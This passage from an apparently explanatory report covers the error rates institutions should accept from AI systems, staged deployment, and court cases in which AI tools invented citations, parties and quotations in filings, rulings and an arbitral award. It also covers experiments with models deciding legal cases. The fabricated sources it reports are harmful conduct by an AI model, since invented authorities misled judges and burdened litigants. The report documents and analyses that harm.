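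A model with a high rate may still answer more questions correctly. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best accuracy in the test, at 79%, and its overall score implies that it answers about 12 questions in 100 wrongly and gives no full answer to 9. Argon answers about 48 correctly and 2 wrongly, and gives no full answer to 50. Suppose that each full answer, right or wrong, saves $20 and that a person handles the rest without error. If an error costs $50, Fable saves $1,220 per hundred questions and Argon saves $900. If an error costs $200, Fable loses $580 and Argon saves $600. Argon becomes the better choice when an error costs more than about $82. The test uses hard recall questions, so these error rates don't apply to casework, but the example shows why the best model for drafting may be a poor choice for making decisions.

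Models have improved at this overall. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) found on an earlier version of the test that the best models gave correct answers only slightly more often than wrong ones. A supplier's own hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it is defined. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2% and, later the same day, 2%. Artificial Analysis measured 50% for the same model on a different test.

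Abstention also depends on a model reporting lower confidence in the answers that are more likely to be wrong. A model that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which cases it should abstain from. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, but the ability to tell successes from failures had improved only on the airline tasks. On GAIA, some of the most recent models were worse at this. An institution should therefore check a system's accuracy on the cases it would keep rather than rely on its reported confidence.

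### How many cases amount to proof?

Suppose that an institution checks n cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that the result leaves plausible at 95% confidence:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

By the statistical rule of three, 3,000 cases without an error show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.1%. That just meets the limit for a system that replaces an error-free clerk where each error costs $20,000. One error in the 3,000 would raise the bound to about 0.16%, and the institution would need some 4,750 cases to bring it back to 0.1%. If the system replaces clerks who err in 2% of cases, the limit is 2.1% and about 140 error-free cases would be enough, but the institution would also need evidence of the clerks' error rate.

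Even a good system can fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.01%, a tenth of the allowed rate, would still make at least one error in 3,000 cases about a quarter of the time. An institution should decide the sample size and the number of permitted errors before it starts, because if it keeps testing until it gets a run without errors, it will eventually get one by luck.

The rule assumes that the sample is random and resembles future cases, that errors are independent, and that the system does not change. If the 3,000 cases are variations on 300 basic situations, they may provide little more information than 300 independent cases, which would give a bound of 1%. If only 100 of the 3,000 cases involve claimants who need an interpreter, the bound for those claimants is 3%. If the supplier updates the system, the whole result may no longer apply.

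The calculation also assumes that the checkers recognise every error. If they spot only 60%, then 3,000 cases with no detected errors put the error rate below 0.17%, not 0.1%. Wrong reference answers can distort the estimate even more. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. A test with that many faults cannot measure an error rate of one in a thousand.

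### From shadow trial to full automation

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum levels of consistency and safety before an agent leaves a pilot, and demand more reliability as it gains autonomy. They argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but an unacceptable autonomous system. Their recommendations and the break-even rule together suggest four stages of deployment. Utah's prescription scheme is an example of staged deployment.

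| Stage | Evidence that should open it | Findings that should reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow trial | Good results on past cases with verified answers, and a working audit record | The record is too poor to reconstruct what the system did |
| Decision support | The upper bound on the system's error rate is below the limit with review | Staff make more errors with the system than without it |
| Automation with abstention | For the cases the system keeps, the upper bound is below the limit without review | Audits find too many errors, or the share of cases passed to staff changes sharply |
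| Full automation | The same bound holds for the hardest cases and for each group of people affected | Any of the above, or one error of a kind that the institution ruled out in advance |

In a shadow trial, the system processes live cases but its outputs have no effect. Clerks decide the same cases without seeing those outputs, so the institution can measure e and h together. Experts then need to check every disagreement and a random sample of agreements, because the clerk and the system may make the same mistake. A large agency can easily find enough cases. The department that runs PIP, for example, made about 60,000 initial decisions a month between 2021 and 2025. The expert checks are harder to complete, since 3,000 of them at an hour each would take one person well over a year.

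A shadow trial cannot measure how staff react to advice from a decision-support system. An accurate system can still make decisions worse if staff accept its mistakes and override its correct answers. The institution should compare the final decisions of staff who have the system with those of staff who don't. It can also plant known errors and count how many of them reviewers catch.

When a system decides only the easier cases and refers the rest to clerks, its error rate must be compared with the clerks' error rate on those easier cases, where they also make fewer mistakes. If clerks err in 2% of all cases but only 0.2% of the easy ones, the highest acceptable error rate for the system falls from 2.1% to 0.3% when each error costs $20,000.

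A fully automated system can no longer abstain, so the institution needs evidence of how it handles the unusual cases that earlier stages sent to staff. There may never be enough of these cases for the rule of three to give a useful bound, in which case the institution should stay at the previous stage. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide catastrophic failures in 1% of cases. An institution can likewise list errors that should halt the system after a single occurrence, such as disclosing a protected address.

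Appeals are too slow to trigger a reversal, but random audits are faster. If a fault raised the error rate to 0.5%, the first monthly audit of 300 decisions would have a 78% chance of including at least one error. A new version of the model should go back to a shadow trial, because the old sample came from a system the institution no longer uses. Reversal is possible only if the institution still has trained staff to take the cases back, and the cost of keeping them must be subtracted from s.

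## What went wrong when lawyers, arbitrators and judges relied on AI?

Since 2023, lawyers and people representing themselves have filed court papers that cite cases an AI model made up. More recently, judges and an arbitrator have issued decisions with the same fault. The other side can challenge a false citation in a filing before the judge decides, but if the citation is in a ruling, the losing side has to find it after the ruling has taken effect.

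### Invented sources in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, maintains the best-known public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026). That is about three times the 712 that Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported in December 2025. Part of the increase may be due to judges learning what to look for.

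*AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database, generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore leaves out errors that nobody noticed and those that a judge ignored or mentioned only in passing. It also can't provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and checked properly.

The 50 most recent entries in a January 2026 version of the database cover two weeks of decisions. People representing themselves account for 30 entries, lawyers for 18, and a prosecutor and a judge for one each. Half of those representing themselves received a warning. Only four of the 50 entries record a fine or an order to pay costs.

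In 47 of the 50 entries, the court found something invented, usually a case, while only 16 involve a real source that the filing misdescribed. AI models may invent sources more often than they misdescribe real ones. But courts also find inventions more easily, because a search for a nonexistent case turns up nothing, whereas someone has to read a real case to discover that a filing misdescribed it. Courts can still miss inventions. In one entry, a federal court in Kansas warned a plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained any hallucinations, and Charlotin's citation-checking software then found at least two.

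Suppliers of legal research software have tried to prevent fabrications by having the AI model search real documents before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The model can still pick the wrong document or misread the right one. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such systems. Suppliers have since had time to improve their products, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but they show that connecting a model to a legal database was not enough to make its answers reliable. The general-purpose models that Artificial Analysis tested in late 2026 still differed widely in how often they guessed, so a lawyer can't assume that a newer product has solved the problem.

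### A Mississippi order with invented parties

In June 2025, teachers, students, parents and organisations sued to block a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programs in public schools and universities. The case, *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, went to Henry Wingate, a federal district judge. On 20 July, Wingate issued a temporary order that stopped the state from enforcing the law.

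*5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) reports that a judge's order in the case named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined it and two officials in roles in which nobody had sued them. The order attributed to the law four phrases that the law does not contain, including "critical race theory". It also relied on statements from four people who did not appear in the case record and who, the appeals court later said, "may not even exist".

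The state's lawyers pointed out errors two days later. On 23 July, Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that was still dated 20 July, and removed the original from the public docket, the court's official list of documents in a case. The state asked him to restore the original, arguing in a filing quoted by News From The States that the appeals court would need a complete record. Wingate refused, holding that the court need not "preserve superseded orders containing clerical errors once corrected", as quoted by Ropes & Gray, a law firm that tracks court rulings on AI.

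The corrected version still cited a case that does not exist, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 appeals court decision. Vance and Bose (2025) reported in *AI ruling?* on 28 July that they had searched for it and could not find it. The citation stayed in the order. Wingate later granted a preliminary injunction, which would have blocked the law until the case ended.

Wingate gave no public explanation until Chuck Grassley, chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for one in October. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write an early draft, which then went onto the docket without the usual review. He called the root cause "a lapse in human oversight". He had removed the original so that nobody would cite it, and confirmed that the clerk's office would keep a copy. The letter does not explain how an invented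 case remained in the version that replaced the original.

The case then reached the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi. At a hearing on 31 August 2026, Rob McDuff, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, accepted that the matter was serious but argued that AI had not told Wingate to grant the order (Vance and Bose, 2026, *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*). According to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*, one of the appeals judges asked whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations had not influenced the decision.

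McDuff may well have been right about the outcome, but an appeals court evaluates a decision mainly by its stated reasons. If some of those reasons are false, the court has no good way to tell whether the judge would have reached the same result without them.

On 22 October 2026 the panel cancelled the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to give the case to someone else. Judge Jerry Smith, writing for the majority, cited "extraordinarily grave errors". The Fifth Circuit rarely reassigns a case, but the panel found that this one met both of the court's tests for doing so, according to Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. The majority also faulted Wingate's reading of Supreme Court precedent, so the inventions were not its only ground. The third judge joined only the final paragraph, which stated the result. The panel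 did not sanction Wingate or decide whether the law is constitutional. The state can enforce the law again while the case continues.

### A New Jersey ruling, despite a ban on AI

A second federal judge, Julien Neals of New Jersey, withdrew a ruling in the same week of July 2025. On 30 June, Neals had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in CorMedix, a company seeking approval for a treatment for catheter infections. Three weeks later, defence lawyers wrote to the court to report errors in the ruling. According to Grassley (2025), these included quoted statements that the defendants denied making, quotations that did not appear in the decisions cited, and wrong outcomes for earlier cases.

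Judge Neals (2025) told the federal courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, which both his staff rules and the law school's policy prohibited. His rule had been unwritten, and he has since put it in writing. In late August, Neals issued a corrected opinion that again refused to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Law360's *Grassley Probes Judges' Possible AI Use In Faulty Rulings*.

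Both judges normally required several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but in both cases an early draft reached the docket without that review. This was an institutional failure, because the same gap would have let through a draft full of human mistakes. The AI tools produced the fabricated material, which was harder to explain away than a misspelled name. An intern ignored Neals's ban on AI, and putting the ban in writing may not stop the next one. A docketing system that blocks any ruling without a reviewer's approval would work whether or not the author had followed the rules on AI.

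Wingate now requires a second law clerk to review every draft independently. Staff must also print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. Printing the cases would have exposed *Cousins*, which doesn't exist, but not the invented plaintiffs, which a reviewer could find only by comparing the draft with the case file.

### An arbitration award with no real authorities

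An arbitrator is a private decision-maker chosen by the parties to a dispute, and the arbitrator's decision is normally binding. In Quebec, the operator of a care home for adults claimed about C$1.2 million from a public health authority for places it had kept available between 2019 and 2022. The authority replied that the operator had missed a 90-day deadline in their agreement by well over two years. The arbitrator, Michel Jeanniot, held a half-day hearing in July 2025, and on 8 August he dismissed the claim because it was late.

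The operator and its trade association, ARIHQ, asked the Quebec Superior Court to annul the award. They first argued that Quebec law forbids contracts from shortening the normal three-year time limit for such claims. This argument failed because a Quebec court cannot annul an award for an error of law. In *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026), Justice Martin Sheehan explained that courts may not review the merits of an award, even if its legal basis is weak.

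Their second argument was that Jeanniot had broken the arbitration procedure by handing part of the decision to an AI tool. According to Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, all five legal sources in the award were fictitious: an academic article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitration award. Sheehan concluded on the balance of probabilities that Jeanniot had improperly delegated decision-making authority, and did not require expert evidence that AI had written anything.

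Jeanniot gave a different account to Global Arbitration Review, a trade publication. He said he had written the award himself and only then asked a legal AI tool to add supporting authorities, "without any intention of altering the substance of the reasoning". He said he had trusted the tool and had not checked what it added.

If that is accurate, the word "delegated" seems too strong, since he had already decided the case before he used the tool to look for citations. He would still have issued reasons that were partly false, and the losing side could not have known which parts were his own. A draft saved before he used the tool could have settled the question. Mayer Brown therefore advises arbitrators to keep a clear record of how they use AI.

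Sheehan allowed arbitrators to use AI much as judges use law clerks or research assistants, but they must remain responsible for the reasoning and the decision. Courts should consider how serious the failing was, how much it damaged the integrity of the process, and how it affected the award. An award can stand despite "minimal or peripheral" use of AI, but this one could not because the fabrications were central to its reasoning.

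According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the court held decision-makers who use AI to a stricter standard than lawyers, because a decision's legitimacy depends on the reasons of the person who made it. The parties had chosen a human arbitrator, unlike those who agree to use the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator.

Under this ruling, the award would probably have stood if Jeanniot had cited five real cases and misunderstood all of them, because courts may not correct an arbitrator's mistakes of law. The award failed because the invented cases cast doubt on whether the chosen arbitrator had done the reasoning. This distinction makes sense if the parties paid for that person's judgment, good or bad, but it does little for a party who loses because the arbitrator misread real cases.

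The operator won a new hearing but was not awarded the money. Sheehan gave the parties 60 days to appoint another arbitrator, who may also find that the claim was late.

### Fines, dismissal, annulment and a new judge

Courts have become stricter with lawyers. In March 2026, in *Whiting v. City of Athens*, a federal appeals court found at least two dozen hallucinated citations across three connected appeals and imposed punitive fines of $15,000 on both lawyers. In *Lexos Media IP v. Overstock.com*, a judge in Kansas sanctioned all five lawyers on a case, with penalties that varied by role. In *Hill v. Workday*, the court penalized a supervising partner who had never read the brief an associate had prepared with an AI tool. In April, in *Ibach v. Stewart*, Alabama's supreme court dismissed an appeal because the hallucinations in the lawyer's briefs left it with "nothing to review".

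| Case | Who relied on AI | Remedy | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Whiting* | Lawyers | Fines | The lawyers |
| *Ibach* | A lawyer | Dismissal of the appeal, $17,200 in fees and a referral to the state bar | The client loses the appeal, and the lawyer faces possible discipline |
| *ARIHQ* | An arbitrator | Annulment and a new arbitrator | Both parties have to argue the case again |
| *Jackson Federation* | A judge's law clerk | Cancelled injunction and a new judge | The plaintiffs lose their protection while the case continues |

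A fine burdens the person who failed to check. The other remedies also burden people like the Mississippi teachers, who had no part in writing the faulty order. An appeals court can hardly leave a faulty ruling in force just because the people it benefits are innocent, but it can limit the delay by telling the next judge how to read the law, as the Fifth Circuit panel did over ten pages.

Judges have faced milder consequences than the people who appear before them. In May 2025, two months before Wingate's order, another federal judge in Mississippi dismissed a self-represented plaintiff's federal claims, partly as a sanction for citing fabricated cases, according to Ropes & Gray. That judge suspected the cases were invented deliberately, so the two situations are not equivalent. Still, Christina Frohock, a law professor at the University of Miami, told Vance and Bose in 2025 that lawyers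 cannot demand an explanation from a judge the way a judge can from them. Grassley made the same complaint in remarks published by the Senate Judiciary Committee and argued that professional standards should apply to everyone who serves a federal court, including judges.

The *ARIHQ* result might also have been different in England, where a party who challenges an award for a serious irregularity must show that the irregularity caused substantial injustice. Mayer Brown suggests that a challenge could fail if the outcome would have been the same without the invented sources. An English court might therefore have asked whether the 90-day deadline alone was enough to defeat the claim.

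### Rules for lawyers and judges

Most of the new rules restate lawyers' old duty to read what they cite. The judges in *Whiting* said that no court paper should contain a citation that a lawyer has not personally read and verified, whether or not it came from AI. English courts describe a lawyer's duty to check AI output against authoritative sources as personal and absolute. According to the UNC Law Library, one U.S. state changed its court rules in 2026 to require verification in filings that their legal authorities "exist and are accurately cited".

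Reminders like these have had limited success. Pfefferkorn notes in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* that lawyers kept citing invented cases despite court orders on AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses. A verification rule does at least make it harder for lawyers to claim they didn't know the risk.

The main American document for judges is the interim guidance that the federal judiciary sent to all its judges and staff on 31 July 2025, about a week after Wingate and Neals withdrew their rulings. A task force set up earlier that year wrote it. According to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), the guidance warns against delegating core judicial functions to AI, including deciding cases. It recommends that users independently verify all AI output and consider whether to disclose their use of AI. It also encourages each court to define which tasks staff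 may use approved tools for.

These are recommendations, and the judiciary intended them to be temporary. The Administrative Office also acknowledged that it did not systematically track nationwide how judges respond to suspected AI use in filings. Without such data, the judiciary would struggle to tell whether its guidance was working. A private database run by one researcher in France has partly filled this gap.

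Canadian Judicial Council guidelines prohibit judges from delegating decisions to any computer program. Sheehan drew on them in *ARIHQ* and applied the same principle to arbitrators. The law firm BLG reads the judgment as guidance for judicial decisions as well (*The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award*, 2026). Quebec's Superior Court had issued a notice about AI to lawyers and the public in October 2023, and in 2025 it imposed the province's first judicial sanction over the use of AI, according to Mondaq.

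Neals's ban is simpler to state than guidance that permits AI after verification, but research software increasingly has AI built in, and even Neals exempts ordinary research tools with AI features that users cannot avoid. A ban also gives staff a reason to hide what they have used. Permitting AI after verification depends on somebody doing the checking, which people under time pressure may skip. A record of which passages came from an AI tool and who checked them would protect a losing party better. The interim guidance does not even require judges to disclose that they used AI.

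### What opponents caught, and what checking cost

The losing side found the first errors in all three decisions. Mississippi's lawyers took two days to find them, and the CorMedix defence took 22. The care home operator and ARIHQ filed their challenges on 5 and 6 November 2025, days before a strict three-month time limit expired. If they had noticed the fabrications a fortnight later, they would probably have had no remedy.

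The losing parties in these cases had lawyers, a reason to check the rulings, and errors that were easy to prove. A party knows who is in its own lawsuit, and a search can show that a case does not exist. Someone without a lawyer would find that search harder, and the winning side has little reason to question a ruling in its favour. Even with capable lawyers on both sides, the citation to *Cousins* remained in the corrected Mississippi order. The state's lawyers had either missed it or failed to get it removed, and journalists raised it publicly before any court did.

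Opponents also need the original document. Wingate had removed the first order from public view, and Smith wrote that the appeals court was "lucky" the state had attached a copy to a later motion. The clerk's office had kept a copy, but outsiders could not easily use it to examine what had gone wrong.

Mayer Brown estimates that checking a citation on a standard legal database takes only minutes. At ten minutes each, Jeanniot could have checked all five sources in under an hour. Instead, the parties spent more than five months on the annulment case and then had to start again with a new arbitrator. When an author skips the check, each later reader has to do it, and searching for a source that does not exist can take longer than finding one that does. Law360's *AI Hallucinations Kill Montreal Arbitrator's Decision* quotes Sheehan, who wrote that invented sources force the other parties and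 the court to spend time looking for them and reviewing the arguments that rely on them.

English arbitration law may shift more of that work to opponents. A party that takes part without objecting to a problem it could have discovered with reasonable diligence can lose the right to challenge the award. Mayer Brown warns that a party that misses an opponent's fake citation during the proceedings might therefore be unable to complain later. Each side would then have to pay its lawyers to check both sets of papers, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The rule would not apply if the invented source first appeared in the arbitrator's final award, because the parties could not have objected earlier.

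## Could an AI decide legal cases?

An AI model with a complete written file and a clear legal question can apply the law as written more consistently than federal judges do. Two experiments support this. An American arbitration body already offers a service in which AI drafts the award. But the evidence so far comes from cases without witnesses, and many ordinary trials depend on whom the judge believes.

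### A car accident in one of two states

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5 a case that Klerman and Spamann had given to 61 U.S. federal judges. A driver had badly injured his passenger, and a court had valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. The judge only had to decide which state's law governed the damages. Kansas capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap.

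The researchers created eight versions of the case by varying three features, each with two options. The court sat in either Wyoming or South Dakota. The accident happened in Kansas while both people lived in Nebraska, or the other way round. Either the passenger or the driver was more sympathetic, for example a paramedic instead of a drug dealer.

Wyoming has a firm rule that courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota has a looser standard, under which courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived. If two Nebraska residents had an accident in Kansas, a Wyoming court should therefore choose Kansas law and a South Dakota court should choose Nebraska law. A judge who always chose the same state's law would be right in half of the eight versions.

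Each judge decided one version within 50 minutes. GPT-5 decided every version 25 times, making 200 decisions.

| Decision-maker | Followed Wyoming's rule | Followed South Dakota's standard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Federal judges | 77% | 46% | 52% |

The judges' overall figure is low partly because 48 of the 61 received a South Dakota version. With an even split between versions, it would have been about 61%. Sympathy had no significant effect on either the judges or GPT-5. The judges may have disliked the cap, since only 31% of them applied it when the law required it for 46%, but the sample is too small to be sure.

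Among the other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro followed the law in 92% of runs, GPT-4o in 90%, and Llama 4 Scout in 50%. GPT-4.1 always chose the state where the two people lived, so it was wrong in every Wyoming run. A court that used it would have made the same mistake in every such case. GPT-5's perfect score comes from 200 answers to eight versions of one dispute, so it can't establish an error rate for other cases.

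### A war crimes appeal

The other experiment, reported in *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2026), repeated a study in which Spamann and Klöhn had asked 31 federal judges to decide an appeal at the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The defendant was a military leader who had supplied an army that committed atrocities. The legal question was whether the prosecution had to prove that he "specifically directed" his help towards the crimes.

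Half of the judges received an earlier decision that did not require such proof, which favored upholding the conviction. The rest received one that did, which favored reversing it. The defendant was either a man who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or one who showed no remorse and publicly ridiculed the tribunal. The researchers considered the difference between the defendants legally irrelevant.

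GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model when the project began, decided each of the four versions 25 times. When precedent favoured conviction but the defendant was sympathetic, it upheld the conviction every time, while only 40% of the judges did. Overall, the judges treated the unsympathetic defendant more harshly, and precedent had no statistically significant effect on their decisions. GPT-4o responded to precedent but not to how sympathetic the defendant was, much like the 91 law students who took part in a later version of the study.

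GPT-4o was still far from following precedent strictly. Posner and Saran's estimates imply that it upheld the conviction in roughly three quarters of the runs in which precedent pointed to reversal. The two researchers suggest that it may be biased towards upholding convictions because appeals courts usually uphold them. The precedents were also persuasive rather than binding, so the judges were free to depart from them.

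Posner and Saran repeated the test with six other models, and five of them decided more like the students than the judges. Sympathy for the defendant did affect the decisions of some models that could read the full file. GPT-4o had worked from summaries of the longest documents, and those summaries may have left out subtler details about the defendant.

### Is the judge who follows the rule the better judge?

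Legal formalists believe judges should apply rules and precedents even when they dislike the result. Legal realists believe judges also respond to morality, policy and their own views, and many think they sometimes should. A formalist would see GPT-5's score as a success, while a realist might worry about a judge who always follows the rule, even when the result is unjust.

Posner and Saran also doubt that all the judges' departures in the accident case were errors. Under South Dakota's standard, judges consider several connections, including where the injury happened, and the shared home state is only "likely" to matter most. One judge chose Kansas law because the passenger had been treated there and the car had come from a Kansas rental company, and a judge could reasonably defend that choice.

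But this doesn't excuse most of the departures. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota rulings that the researchers counted as wrong, the judge considered where the two people lived at the time of the lawsuit, although the law required considering where they lived at the time of the accident. These were ordinary mistakes by judges working under time pressure without clerks, and a computer check of their drafts might have caught them.

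The Kansas cap also shows two ways a judge can avoid an unjust rule. In 2019, after the experiment, the state's supreme court struck down the cap because it violated the right to a jury trial. The court gave its reasons openly, so lawyers could attack them and legislators could respond. A judge who quietly chooses Nebraska law to avoid the cap gives the losing side much less to challenge. None of the judges in the war crimes study mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it seems to have influenced them.

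Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o was probably a worse judge than the professionals because it decided like a student, and few people would want students as judges. That is a lot to infer from one case, since students may be worse than judges at running a trial but better at ignoring a defendant's insults to the court.

Bail is a favourable example for formalists. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant would flee. Posner and Saran cite a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues, who estimated that a statistical model could cut jailing by 41.9% without increasing crime. The judges did worse partly because many also considered the seriousness of the charge. But few legal questions depend on a single outcome that researchers can measure.

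### What the case files left out

Both experiments gave the decision-maker settled facts, competent arguments from both sides and the relevant legal sources. The models did not have to find cases, so they had little opportunity to invent citations like those that have embarrassed lawyers and judges.

In a live dispute, someone first has to establish the facts, because a model that applies the law perfectly to the wrong facts can still reach the wrong result. Suppose a tenant says she reported the damp in March, and the landlord says he heard nothing until June. The judge may need to ask why her phone shows no message, notice that she is describing a call, and give her a week to find the phone bill. If neither side has a lawyer, the judge may also have to work out what the legal claim is.

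### Unstable answers

Several studies in Posner and Saran's literature review found AI models unreliable on legal questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 a set of hypothetical disputes and asked which side should win. The models often gave different answers to exactly the same question, even with deliberate randomness turned off. Some did so on up to half of the questions. Choi, and separately Waldon and colleagues, found that small changes in wording could also change the answers, although the review does not name the models they tested.

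GPT-4o's decisions in the war crimes case had the same weakness. When Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with settings meant to reproduce the original answers, 24 of the 100 outcomes changed. The overall pattern stayed the same, but a defendant's conviction could depend on the day the model was run.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to take sympathy into account, sympathy still had no measurable effect, but the effect of precedent disappeared. When they asked it to assess the conviction as a legal scholar instead of a judge, the defendant's character began to matter. When they told it to decide as a legal realist, it upheld the same conviction as before but added policy arguments.

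GPT-5 was much more consistent, giving the same answer in all 25 runs of each version of the accident case. Its results did not change when Posner and Saran told it that it was in an experiment and which features they had varied. The high instability figures for GPT-4o and its contemporaries are therefore a poor guide to current models. But the accident case was designed to have a clear answer, and instability is more likely to matter in close cases. A court would need to test its chosen model on close cases, using many rewordings of each file.

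Even if every model were perfectly stable, different models could still disagree. GPT-5 and GPT-4.1 would have named opposite winners in every Wyoming case, so whoever chose the model would have chosen the result. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* compares choosing a model to choosing an arbitrator.

### An AI arbitrator that needs a human signature

The American Arbitration Association and its international division (AAA-ICDR) have avoided some of these problems by limiting which cases their AI system can decide. In November 2025, they opened the "AI arbitrator" to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone (AAA-ICDR, 2025). Both parties must agree to use it, or the case follows the ordinary process. The system learned from examples labelled by experts and from past AAA construction awards, more than 1,500 of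 them according to Mayer Brown (2025).

AAA-ICDR's web page *AI Arbitrator* describes how the service handles a case. The parties submit their arguments, evidence and legal sources. The AI summarises them, and each party can confirm or correct the summary. The AI then analyses the main issues for a human arbitrator, who can edit its summaries and give it feedback on the analysis. It then drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues.

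The check of the summary is sensible because it lets a party correct a misunderstood claim before anyone decides the case. Consent also helps because it reduces the risk of a later challenge on the ground that the tribunal exceeded its powers, as Akin's *International Arbitration* (2026) notes. The Quebec court's annulment in *ARIHQ* makes that risk easier to appreciate.

However, the parties never see the AI's analysis of the issues or its draft award, so they cannot tell whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it after a quick read. Gorer (2026), in *AI Arbitration*, warns that arbitrators could end up reviewing a machine's conclusions instead of deciding cases independently. An arbitrator could guard against this by noting a provisional view before opening the draft. The association could also publish how often arbitrators change the draft's outcome, although a low rate might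 mean either that the drafts were good or that arbitrators did not check them carefully enough.

AAA-ICDR advertises decisions that are 20% to 25% faster and 35% to 45% cheaper, and attributes similar figures to "early results". But a promotional sheet by AAA-ICDR (2025), dated almost four weeks before the launch, already gave savings of "35%+", so that number must have come from tests or estimates rather than from paying parties' completed cases. The web page gives no number of cases or awards and no method of comparison. In February 2026, The Verge's *The surprising case for AI judges* reported that the service had one case on its docket.

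The savings are therefore still unverified. To measure them, the association would have to compare the service's fees and times with those of similar documents-only cases, because parties who volunteer for a new service may have simpler disputes. Until the association publishes the number of awards and their outcomes, the service is useful mainly as an example of careful design.

### Small claims that nobody hears

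Bridget McCormack, the association's president at the time, made a broader case for AI decisions in her interview with The Verge. She said that 92% of Americans and most small businesses cannot afford help with their legal problems. McCormack was promoting her organisation's product and has since joined an AI company, according to Law360's *AAA President Joining Clio To Lead Courts Expansion*. But her point about affordability doesn't depend on the product. Someone who would otherwise give up a $600 claim would be choosing between an AI decision and none.

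Suppose 100 people abandon small claims, and 60 of them deserved to win. Without a hearing, all 60 wrongly get nothing. An AI that erred in 10% of cases would reduce wrong results from 60 to 10. But four of those 10 would be orders against people who owed nothing and whom nobody would otherwise have pursued. The total harm would fall, but some of it would shift to them, and they would need an easy way to challenge the result.

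McCormack also argues that people accept a loss more readily if they feel heard and understand the reasons. An AI has time to listen to everyone and can ask whether it has understood them correctly. But a claimant can feel heard even if the system gave her evidence no weight. A court should therefore measure whether corrections to the AI's summary ever change the outcome, as well as whether people liked the process.

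Consent may also mean less in small claims than between two construction companies. Horton (2024) argues in *Forced Robot Arbitration* that AI decisions are most likely to spread through arbitration clauses that companies impose on customers and employees. A phone customer who agreed to an AI arbitrator on page 30 of a contract has not made much of a choice. A fairer rule would require consent after the dispute arises and leave the customer another affordable option.

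### Is a litigant owed a human judge?

A court judgment can lead to someone having their wages seized or losing their home. The argument for a human judge is that anyone who suffers such a loss is owed a person who is accountable for the decision. A judge can be questioned, disciplined or removed, and the public has some influence over who becomes a judge. Posner and Saran doubt that voters would accept a machine they had no such influence over.

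A court that adopted an AI could answer for it as a hospital answers for its equipment, by paying compensation and replacing a faulty model. But it could explain why the AI disbelieved a particular witness only by repeating the AI's own explanation, which might not match the real cause. Human judges' reasons can be incomplete too, as the war crimes study suggests, so having a human judge does not guarantee an honest explanation. The stronger argument for a human judge is that a particular person has taken responsibility for the decision and can lose something if it was careless.

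Posner and Saran suggest that AI might resolve low-stakes disputes that need only a mechanical application of rules, subject to review by human judges. A judge who signs 200 AI drafts a day is responsible for them only in name. The review would protect litigants better if the judge heard the case afresh instead of starting from the AI's draft.

The average cost per case would depend on how many people asked for a human hearing. If an AI decision cost $10 and a hearing $300, the average would be $70 if 20% of cases went to a hearing and $190 if 60% did. A court could discourage requests by charging a fee, but the fee would often deter people who already could not afford a hearing. Gorer fears a two-tier system in which large disputes get human deliberation and small ones get AI. People who cannot afford to sue are already in a lower tier, and an AI decision would help them only if they could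 still reach a judge for no more than the claim is worth.

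## What do trials show about AI in medical care?

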